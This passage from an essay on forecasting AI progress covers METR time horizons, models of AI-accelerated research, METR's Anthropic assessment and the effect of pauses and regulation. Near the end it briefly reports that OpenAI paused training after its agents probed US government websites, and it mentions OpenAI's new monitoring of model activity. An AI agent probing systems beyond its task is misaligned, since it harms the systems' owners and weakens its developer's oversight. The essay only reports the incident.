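To check this, they looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each built with the same algorithms at several sizes. They predicted that the logarithm of the horizon would rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. A shared slope accounted for 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after they adjusted for Meta having trained its larger Llama models on no more text than the smaller ones. The gains flattened somewhat at the largest sizes, and they don't consider two families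 decisive evidence.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its spending up to 2030, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. An AI with a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, a delay of four years. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. The 80% milestone is further off because horizons at 80% success are about a fifth as long, so reaching one month takes about 2.3 more doublings. If those doublings add three years of delay, each must take about 15 months longer than the usual seven months.

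That forecast started from the seven-month trend, and the horizon is now far above it. The horizon has to double 2.6 times to go from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours. That would happen in autumn 2027 at METR's current estimate of the pace, or in mid-2028 at the old seven-month pace. Either way, the 50% milestone comes before the slowdown or soon after it starts, so most of the four-year delay disappears even if the limit stays the same. A forecaster who includes a slowdown therefore has to get both its date and the earlier pace right.

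*Slowdown After 2028* also forecasts a slowdown, but with a more pessimistic outcome. It predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, just as natural text runs out, so repeating the progress of the six years after ChatGPT might take another 20 to 25 years. This depends on reasoning training mostly drawing out abilities that the pretrained model already has, which the essay presents only as a possibility.

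These forecasts also depend on compute being the bottleneck in research. METR's report on Anthropic casts doubt on the strongest version of that assumption. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of compute for experiments, which rules out views he has seen economists endorse. He still thinks compute could become the bottleneck later. METR found no bottlenecks, but outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of them, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement).

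### Scoring a slowdown with a named cause

Few forecasts of a slowdown are specific enough to score. One exception is a post from early 2026, which gave a rate, a cause and a time frame. Time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow to the earlier rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable fraction of companies' compute.

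The mechanism is sound. Suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year and reinforcement learning takes 1% of it. If the company raises that share to 10% in one year, compute for reinforcement learning grows 40-fold, and if it raises the share to 50% the next year, it grows another 20-fold. After that the share has little room to grow, so compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute. The gains already made would remain. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years instead of every seven months, they would end up about ten times longer than on the old trend, a lead of about two years.

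In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year. That is evidence against the post's forecast for the first year of its window, but it isn't conclusive. METR's February and November estimates by themselves would fit the old seven-month pace, though the February estimate is too uncertain, and the two sets of tasks too different, to settle it. A line fitted to a year or two of models would also take time to reflect a slowdown in the last few months.

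The post could still be right about 2027. It could also be right about reinforcement learning but wrong about the pace of progress, if something else compensated. The author allowed for this and added that progress might speed up instead.

### Whether to include a limit

Forecasts of limits have tended to predict shortages correctly but wrongly expect them to slow progress. High-quality text became scarce in 2024, and loss stalled at OpenAI, but in both cases developers found another way to use their compute before ability slowed. Anyone who lowered their forecast of ability for 2025 or 2026 to allow for a limit therefore adjusted it in the wrong direction.

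The trend already reflects some scarcity, since chips were in short supply throughout the years when training compute grew four- or fivefold. A correction should therefore account only for shortages that get worse.

Yet the share of the world's chips that one training run takes can't keep rising indefinitely, and leaving that out would eventually make a forecast badly wrong. Forecasters don't know when the limit will take effect, but one way to deal with that is to average over possible dates instead of choosing one. Suppose compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, that a limit will halve this rate, and that the limit is equally likely to take effect at the start of any year from 2027 to 2032. Counting from the start of 2027, the average forecast for the end of that year is 0.55 orders of magnitude of growth instead of 0.6, a difference too small to matter. By the end of 2030 it is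 1.9 instead of 2.4, which is ten months of growth at the original rate and worth including. Someone who had picked 2027 would forecast 1.2 by the end of 2030, and would be off by two years of growth if the limit came in 2031.

The forecaster can then move the dates as evidence comes in. Several times a year, Epoch AI publishes how fast chip sales, the largest data centre and companies' spending are growing. If training runs kept growing fivefold while growth in chip sales fell well below the present 2.5-fold, the limit would be getting closer, probably some time before the effect appeared in the time horizon.

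## Adding AI that speeds up AI research

A shortage of chips or power would slow AI progress. AI systems that help build their successors could speed it up, and several forecasters have modelled this. Their models have between 3 and 33 parameters, so comparing them shows how much difference the extra detail makes.

### How the loop works

Suppose AI systems can do a fraction f of the tasks in AI research, so fast that those tasks take almost no time. The human researchers can then spend all their time on the remaining tasks, and the work as a whole goes

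1 ÷ (1 − f)

times as fast. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Automating a quarter of the tasks makes the work 1.33 times as fast, automating half doubles the speed, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Most of the gain therefore comes late. A company can automate a large share of its research before the trend in AI progress changes much.

Faster research produces better AI, which can do a larger share of research tasks and speed up research again. But new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and testing ideas takes compute, which extra AI labour can't supply. This feedback loop accelerates progress only while its gains outweigh both effects.

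A trend fitted to data from before AI sped up AI research can't capture that effect, so a forecaster who fitted a line to the years 2019 to 2025 had to get any estimate of its strength from somewhere else. In early 2025, AI may not have been speeding up programmers at all. METR (2026) found in a trial that developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. METR thinks AI probably helped more by early 2026, but calls its newer data very weak evidence of how much. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

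Refitting the line later solves only part of the problem, because the new slope includes AI's current help, but the forecast then assumes that the help will stop growing.

### AI 2027 and titotal's critique

The best-known forecast to include AI speeding up AI research accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). In the scenario, a company has a superhuman coder by March 2027, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The writers considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later, 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2030 for Eli Lifland.

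Their simpler timeline model started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It ended at the horizon each forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need, which was a month and a half for Nikola Jurkovic and ten years for Lifland. The model gave about 40% probability to a steady doubling time and about as much to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The table shows how much this choice matters without any help from AI. Its last column, in which doublings get harder, is for comparison.

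| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months | 72 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months | 168 months |

On the shrinking curve, the total time for any number of doublings can't exceed 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1), at which point the time horizon becomes infinite. The pseudonymous physicist titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that this date doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so an AI with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach infinity on the same day. The model also treated the 10% as certain, although it was one of the model's most influential numbers.

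The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how easy a doubling is depends on what the AI can already do. This answers the objection about the nanosecond but provides no evidence for the 10%. The group defends the shape of the curve mainly with a conceptual argument. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI ever arrives, the curve must at some point rise faster than an exponential. The argument seems sound if one accepts the definition, but it doesn't show when the faster growth begins. Lifland estimated how much easier each successive doubling gets, without looking at what his answers implied for the model, and got 7% for one range of task lengths and 30% for another.

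titotal's second line of attack was to run the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic himself had estimated that AI help made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. The cause was a bug in the feedback term. The median speed-up from AI was about 1.1 at the start, and Lifland's estimate for a superhuman coder was 8.5. Halfway between them, the code used the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the part above 1, so the geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5, plus 1, or 1.87.

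Fixing the bug moved the median date by nine months. Together with fixes for other problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, the fix moved Lifland's median in this model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The corrected model also fits past time horizons better when run backwards, though the group attributes much of that to luck, since nobody had tested this before publication.

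Some of the code also differed from the write-up. The group's preferred model began with a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning tasks, but the simulation never used that curve. Each forecaster entered a date instead, and Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the fitted curve's 80% interval. The group replies that the curve informed the dates, that the write-up listed them, and that the group misrepresented nothing, though it has since clarified the text. titotal withdrew one accusation, that the write-up had left out the date parameter. The group accepted that a widely shared graph of the forecast didn't come from the model, and later found a separate bug in the graph.

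The deeper disagreement is about how complex the model should be. titotal fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to the same 11 data points. Both fitted almost equally well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal argues that with so little data, a more complicated model is often worse. The group agrees that many curves fit, but says that if it had left out a dynamic it thought important, it would have had to adjust the forecast by intuition anyway, and that including the dynamic in the model is more transparent.

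In June 2025, titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted the data, without endorsing any. One used Jurkovic's median parameters, including the feedback from AI speeding up AI research, and reached an 80% time horizon of 250 hours (a month and a half of work) in mid-2026. METR's highest estimate in November 2026 was 27 hours at 50% success, which is perhaps 5 hours at 80% if the usual ratio of about five still holds. That would make the curve about 50 times too high. A steady 4.5-month doubling time, with no feedback and no bend, gives 5.4 hours.

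### Thirty-three parameters

In December 2025 the group replaced its models with the AI Futures Model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists three possibilities that a plain extrapolation of time horizons misses: growth in compute, staff and data may slow, AI may speed up research, and long horizons may be easier to double than short ones. The new model includes all of these except data, which it assumes will keep pace with algorithms.

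It simulates progress in stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder. In the second, AI develops research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. This stage ends when its taste matches the best human researcher's, a milestone the group calls the Superhuman AI Researcher. After that, AI systems improve themselves, and the outcome depends on whether their taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. In some simulations superintelligence follows within months, and in others the process stalls until more compute arrives.

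The change of model moved the group's median for full coding automation three to five years later, mainly because the new model predicts that AI will speed up research less before coding is fully automated. This change affected the group's views more than new evidence did. With Lifland's parameters, the model's median was late 2030, which he adjusted to mid-2032 to account for unknown mistakes and possible data shortages.

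Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, counted 33 parameters in the model and found it extremely sensitive to the one that sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets, which titotal had also criticized. Changing this parameter could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The other parameters may be worth including, but estimating them carefully can't make up for that 21-year range.

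### Eight parameters

Kwa wrote METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* in February 2026, after about 15 hours of work. His model doesn't use time horizons. It has two equations:

S′ = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ (C × S))^v)

S is the efficiency of algorithms and S′ is how fast it rises. L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated. The first equation multiplies human labour by 1 ÷ (1 − f) to account for automation, then combines it with compute. The exponents α and ζ set how much each contributes, and β sets how quickly software gets harder to improve. In the second equation, C × S is effective compute, E is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how fast automation rises with effective compute. A higher S raises f, which in turn makes S rise faster.

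Kwa drew each parameter from a range of educated guesses. He put f at 25% to 50% in January 2026 and assumed that algorithms were improving fivefold a year. He also made conservative choices: AI never automates quite all of the research, and no task can substitute for another. In the median simulation, AI automates more than 99% of AI research in 2032. (The note gives both mid-2032 and late 2032.)

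The date is much more sensitive to β and v than to the other parameters. A higher β delays it, but even a β of 0.9 gives 2034. A lower v also delays it, but lowering v alone would push the date past 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation took more than a 37-fold increase in effective compute. How research divides between labour and compute hardly matters, because both grow quickly.

Rearranging the second equation shows that the speed-up of human labour (the uplift), 1 ÷ (1 − f), equals 1 + (C × S ÷ E)^v. Uplift minus one is a power of effective compute, so it doubles at regular intervals when effective compute grows at a constant rate. In Kwa's model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and algorithms improve fivefold a year, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. With a middle value of v, uplift minus one then doubles about every nine months, and research reaches 99% automation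 in autumn 2031.

That calculation has no feedback in it, yet it gives an earlier date than the full model. In most of Kwa's simulations, software improves very fast but at a falling percentage rate. Compute and hiring grow more slowly after 2029 and ideas get harder to find, and together these outweigh the help from AI. The feedback loop mostly counteracts this slowdown rather than producing an explosion.

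Kwa wanted to backtest the model on data from before 2026, but thinks this is probably infeasible. The model's main effect is the automation of AI research, and there was hardly any before 2025. Backtesting, the usual way to check whether a factor belongs in a model, therefore probably can't be used for the most important one.

### Three parameters

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had also grown wary of time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* prefers coding uplift. Its small model, which the introduction used as an example, assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

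months to the Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

With Kokotajlo's figures, the formula gives the same 21 months, or May 2028, as before. The table changes one figure at a time.

| Figure changed | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None (uplift 2 today, doubling in 5 months, 20 needed) | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift of 4 today | 13 | September 2027 |
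| Uplift of 1.2 today | 33 | May 2029 |
| Doubling in 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling in 9 months | 38 | October 2029 |
| Uplift of 32 needed | 25 | September 2028 |

The choice of finish line affects the forecast least, which is the method's advantage over time horizons. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the median value in the full model, moves the forecast date back by only four months.

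The starting point is much less certain. An uplift of 4 is the average from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026, while 1.2 is close to the top of what METR measured. METR's volunteers probably included too few of the people AI helps most. In July, Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. He calculates that if each line is as good as before, coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, but he notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

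The doubling time has a similar problem. Uplift in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos, one of the models in use, was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The doubling time would be distorted if staff had become more enthusiastic between surveys, though not if they always exaggerated by the same proportion.

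This small model extrapolates the trend in how much AI helps, but doesn't let that help feed back into the rate of progress. The difference between May 2028 and Kwa's 2032 comes partly from Kwa's milestone being harder to reach, but a lot of it comes from the doubling time. Kokotajlo's 5-month doubling time is about what Kwa's model gives at the fastest end of his range for v.

### How the dates moved

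The scenario in *AI 2027* contains dated numbers, so its writers could grade it. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project compared how far each quantity had moved with the scenario's predictions, and found that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. OpenAI's yearly revenue was slightly ahead, at around $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, were well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%.

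The overall figure depends on how the group averaged. The mean of the 15 separate predictions is 75%, but seven of them were about compute, so the group averaged by category instead. The grade for time horizons depends on which forecast is used for comparison. Progress was at 104% of the pace of a typical simulation that reached the scenario's date, but only 66% of the pace of the faulty graph that the group had circulated.

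The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's contribution to research, the factor that made the scenario distinctive, had reached only 17% of its predicted value, and that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres. A reply on the blog notes that revenue has since exceeded the scenario's prediction. The 17% was low mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, the starting point for the comparison.

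In August the group put the overall pace at 70% to 90%. It calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a 75% pace and in early 2028 at a 60% pace. The table shows how its members' own median dates for automated coding changed. Before August the group had not settled whether to assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so only the August dates are clearly based on that assumption.

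| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | New model, with less early help from AI |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added as evidence |

The April change shows how much judgment goes into even a model with 33 parameters. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new pace.

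In November, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts again. They now all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, at some point in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also estimate that the speed-up due to AI, which nine months earlier had been the *AI 2027* scenario's worst prediction, is now five months ahead of the scenario.

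The faulty 2025 model's median of August 2027 now looks closer to the group's views than the corrected model's November 2029, but that doesn't justify the error. The 2025 model overstated how much AI would help in the early years, and its successor seems to have understated how much AI would help in late 2026.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The main reason for the November change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR did it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed around fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free.

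METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

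A forecaster calculates AI's part of the speed-up by multiplying the extra speed by AI's share of it, which METR guesses is about 80%. With an overall speed-up of 1.9, the extra speed is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. AI alone would then give a speed-up of about 1.7, in line with the figure Lifland and colleagues use. The table shows the results for other combinations.

| Overall speed-up | AI's part if its share is 80% | AI's part if its share is 50% |
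|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3.0 | 2.60 | 2.00 |

The share is the less reliable number. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Anthropic's pace first picked up in late 2025, which is also when large-scale reinforcement learning reached the company, according to nostalgebraist.

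Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks a likely driver is the compute that researchers use to try out ideas, as distinct from the compute for the final training run. If he is right, much of the speed-up came from an ordinary input that the supply of chips will limit, and a forecaster should not let it compound. Tadepalli earlier wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings. He adds that the findings concern only the automation of AI research. Some people expect progress to stall after that, for lack of data on other kinds of work, and METR's evidence gives them no reason to change their minds.

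Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides are very unsure how to combine it.

Secrecy also delayed the news. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible but thought the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section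 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The AI Futures Project published its August forecast during this period, so part of its miss came from a gap in the public data that no choice of model would have filled.

### Would a smaller model have done better?

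A smaller model would have predicted the size of the speed-up no better. Running Kwa's model from January to November 2026 with middle values gives an uplift of about 2.3 for human labour. But α is only about 0.2 with those values, so software improves 1.2 times as fast as it would with no AI help. Setting every relevant parameter to the most aggressive end of its range raises this to 1.8. Total progress would speed up less than software, because AI does little to make training compute grow faster. Kokotajlo's three parameters imply a coding uplift of 2.5 by November, which also converts to a software speed-up of about 1.2.

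Both small models underestimate the speed-up for the same reason as the large one. They start from a labour uplift of around 2, which in both has only a weak effect on progress. Labour uplift alone would have to be about 14 to speed up progress 1.7 times if α is 0.2, or 4.5 if α is 0.35, the highest value in Kwa's range. So either AI was helping Anthropic's researchers much more than forecasters thought, or labour matters more to progress than they assumed, or METR's figure is too high. Adding another parameter to the large model would not help decide between these explanations.

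A model's size has affected its forecast dates less than the numbers people put into it. In August, Kokotajlo's full forecast and his three-parameter version differed by six months, while he and Lifland, using the same 33-parameter model, differed by more than two years. The November update shows the same thing. Extending the trend in research taste, with no further acceleration, gave the Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, and extrapolating staff reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The full model gave February 2027, after the group discarded every simulation that didn't match METR's estimate.

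That earliest date deserves the least trust. Under the model, the observed speed-up had less than a 4% chance, so the simulations that matched it come from the extremes of the model's assumptions. In a typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Those simulations may match METR's number for the wrong reasons. When the group also required simulations to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later.

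The large model has been more useful for comparing policies and for helping its makers discover that they were wrong. But a forecaster who only wants a date would probably do best with the three- or eight-parameter version and a wide range for how fast AI's help with research grows, keeping in mind that the forecast depends mostly on that range.

A forecast with no feedback term would have done well for a while. The steady trend line from early 2025, which doubled every 4.5 months, was still close to METR's time horizon in November 2026. But forecasts for more distant milestones would already differ. Kokotajlo requires a one-year horizon for an Automated Coder, which is 8.5 doublings from an 80% horizon of 5.4 hours. At METR's 3.6 months per doubling, that would take until mid-2029, about a year and a half after his August date.

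The gap then grows quickly. The next table uses 1.7 for AI's part of the speed-up today and measures progress in years at the old pace.

| Assumption about AI's help | Progress in the next year | Progress in the next two years |
|---|---|---|
| None (the old line) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Stays at today's level (a refitted line) | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| The extra 0.7 doubles every year | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| The extra 0.7 doubles every 5 months | 2.8 | 13.3 |

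For a one-year forecast, refitting the line captures most of the effect unless AI's help is growing very fast. For a two-year forecast, the refitted line could be about right, or it could miss ten years' worth of progress. The only data on how fast the overall speed-up grows come from one company over about a year.

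## Handling regulation and deliberate pauses

Forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research usually assume that nobody slows the research on purpose. That was a safe assumption for years. But in the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training some of its strongest models, Anthropic postponed a training run, and members of Congress proposed giving the government power to block dangerous models.

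### Ignoring policy, assuming it away or weighting it

The easiest option is to leave policy out and extend the trend. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that American states have led AI regulation so far. Time horizons grew under those rules, so extending the trend assumes that restraint will stay about as light as it has been.

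A forecaster can instead assume that no regulation or deliberate pause will slow AI development, and state that assumption. The AI Futures Project did this in August 2026, and its forecast dates are now conditional on AI development going "as fast as is technically feasible". The group thinks this is more informative than estimating how likely various levels of slowdown are. It also admitted that its earlier forecasts had been unclear on this point and that it hadn't thought much about the question.

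The choice suits a group that knows far more about AI research than about Congress. It also gives the group a baseline, so they can run the same model with a policy added and see how much the forecast dates change.

The remaining option is to estimate how likely a slowdown is. The forecaster lists the policies that might take effect, makes a forecast under each, and averages the forecasts, weighting each by how likely its policy is. This takes the most work, and the probabilities are guesses.

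### When the condition drops out

In November Lifland and colleagues titled their update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The text adds a condition in brackets, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", which anyone who reads only the title will miss. The same post calls it incredibly urgent to pause or slow frontier development, so the forecasters are campaigning for the slowdown that their forecast assumes won't happen. If they succeed, and 2027 ends without an intelligence explosion, their forecast won't have been wrong, because its condition wasn't met.

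A legislator who mistakes the date for a prediction might decide that regulation is pointless because the important events will be over by 2028, even though the date assumes that nobody regulates before then.

Readers could easily make a similar mistake about the *AI 2027* scenario. *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, asks whether its writers really think things will move that fast and answers "Sort of no".

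### How far a pause moves the line

Suppose the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, METR's current estimate, and all the leading companies stop work for two weeks and then carry on as before. Every later milestone arrives two weeks late, but the doubling time stays the same. At any point after the pause, the horizon is about 9% shorter than it would have been, so just under 25 hours instead of 27. Nobody could detect that difference in METR's data, where the confidence interval for a single model has run from 5 to 66 hours.

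A wait that comes with every new model does change the slope. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants a law requiring a company that has trained a much stronger model to wait before using it to help build the next one. He recommends 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic will start with 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

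Take a wait of 75 days, or about 2.5 months, and a new generation of models every six months. If all progress stops during the wait, each generation still brings 1.67 doublings but now takes 8.5 months:

new doubling time = old doubling time × (generation + wait) ÷ generation = 3.6 × 8.5 ÷ 6 = 5.1 months

The horizon then grows about fivefold a year instead of tenfold. Going from 27 hours to a working month takes a little over 13 months instead of nine and a half.

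Progress wouldn't stop, though, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research 1.7 times as fast and the old one makes it 1.5 times as fast. Research would then run at 88% of the speed possible with the new model, and a 75-day wait would lose about 9 days of progress. The doubling time would rise only to about 3.8 months.

Full simulations also give fairly small delays. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Both delays are more than twice the length of the wait, presumably because the wait applies to each of several generations of models that come before ASI.

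Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the first by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4. He calls his assumptions generous because he applies the wait to every small improvement from January 2027. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could probably use minor upgrades immediately.

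Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei calls this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's modelling suggests the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. They can both be right, since a company may lose its lead in six weeks while its research continues almost as before.

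A limit on compute would do much more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of compute that companies use to make AI more capable. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute that way. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

Lifland, Larsen and Dean all belong to the AI Futures Project, and Gould and Bostock used its model, so these estimates aren't independent. An earlier version of that model badly underestimated the speed-up at Anthropic, so the estimates are more trustworthy for ranking the policies than for the exact number of weeks.

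### What policy has done so far

American export controls may have had the largest effect, but mostly on China. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US has nine times as much AI compute as China. If the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, a ninefold gap equals about a year and a half of growth. Yet a comparison that the AI Futures Project cited in August put the best Chinese models only about four months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, though the group suspects the true gap is larger.

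Compute is an unreliable guide to the gap. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies can train on the outputs of American models and steal American algorithms, so slowing the American companies would slow the Chinese ones too. The ninefold figure also covers each country's total compute, not the size of its largest training run. Nobody knows how strong Chinese models would be if the controls had never existed.

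Most AI forecasts are about the strongest models in the world, which are American, so a forecaster can usually leave export controls out. Someone forecasting Chinese models can rely on the Chinese trend since 2022, unless the controls change. Parrack adds a reason to expect the gap between American and Chinese models to widen. As AI does more of the research, a country with more compute can run more AI researchers.

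The European Union's AI Act has had little chance to affect AI progress. According to The National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, not the training of the strongest models, so they probably would not have changed time horizons much even on the original schedule.

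OpenAI's pauses are the clearest test. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, following a hacking incident involving the AI startup Hugging Face. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company paused training again in September after its agents behaved unexpectedly on government websites. OpenAI later said that pause lasted from September 20 to October 1.

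The two pauses add up to about 25 days. If the whole industry had made no progress for that long, time horizons would be about 15% shorter. The real effect must be much smaller, because other companies kept working and the first pause covered only one kind of training. METR still measured a doubling time of 3.6 months in November, but a line fitted to a year or more of models would hardly show a gap of a few weeks.

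OpenAI's new monitoring could delay progress more than the pauses did. The company estimates that monitoring its models' activity adds roughly 20% to the compute it uses to run them. If a developer had that overhead on all its compute, the same chips would do about 17% less useful work, a loss of about seven weeks of growth at fourfold a year. That is an upper limit, since not all compute needs monitoring. The delay would happen once and would not change the rate of growth afterward.

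Frequent pauses would change the slope of the trend. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, and if the whole industry lost 25 days in every three months, a 3.6-month doubling time would lengthen to about 5 months.

Taken literally, the AI Futures Project's August condition had already failed when the group adopted it, because OpenAI had just slowed down on purpose. The November wording rules out only a "substantial" slowdown, which is more realistic but harder to check. A forecaster could make the condition easier to check by setting a limit, such as no more than 30 days of deliberate delay across the leading companies.

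### Proposals in Washington

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 inviting developers to submit their strongest models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In September he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay ahead.

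Congress is considering stronger measures. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years to hire a licensed outside assessor, who would report to the Commerce Department every six months. Reports alone wouldn't slow development, but according to the newsletter Transformer, this bill and two rival proposals would all let the government block dangerous models. The draft SAFE AI Act, one of the rivals, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. None of the three had become law as of December 4.

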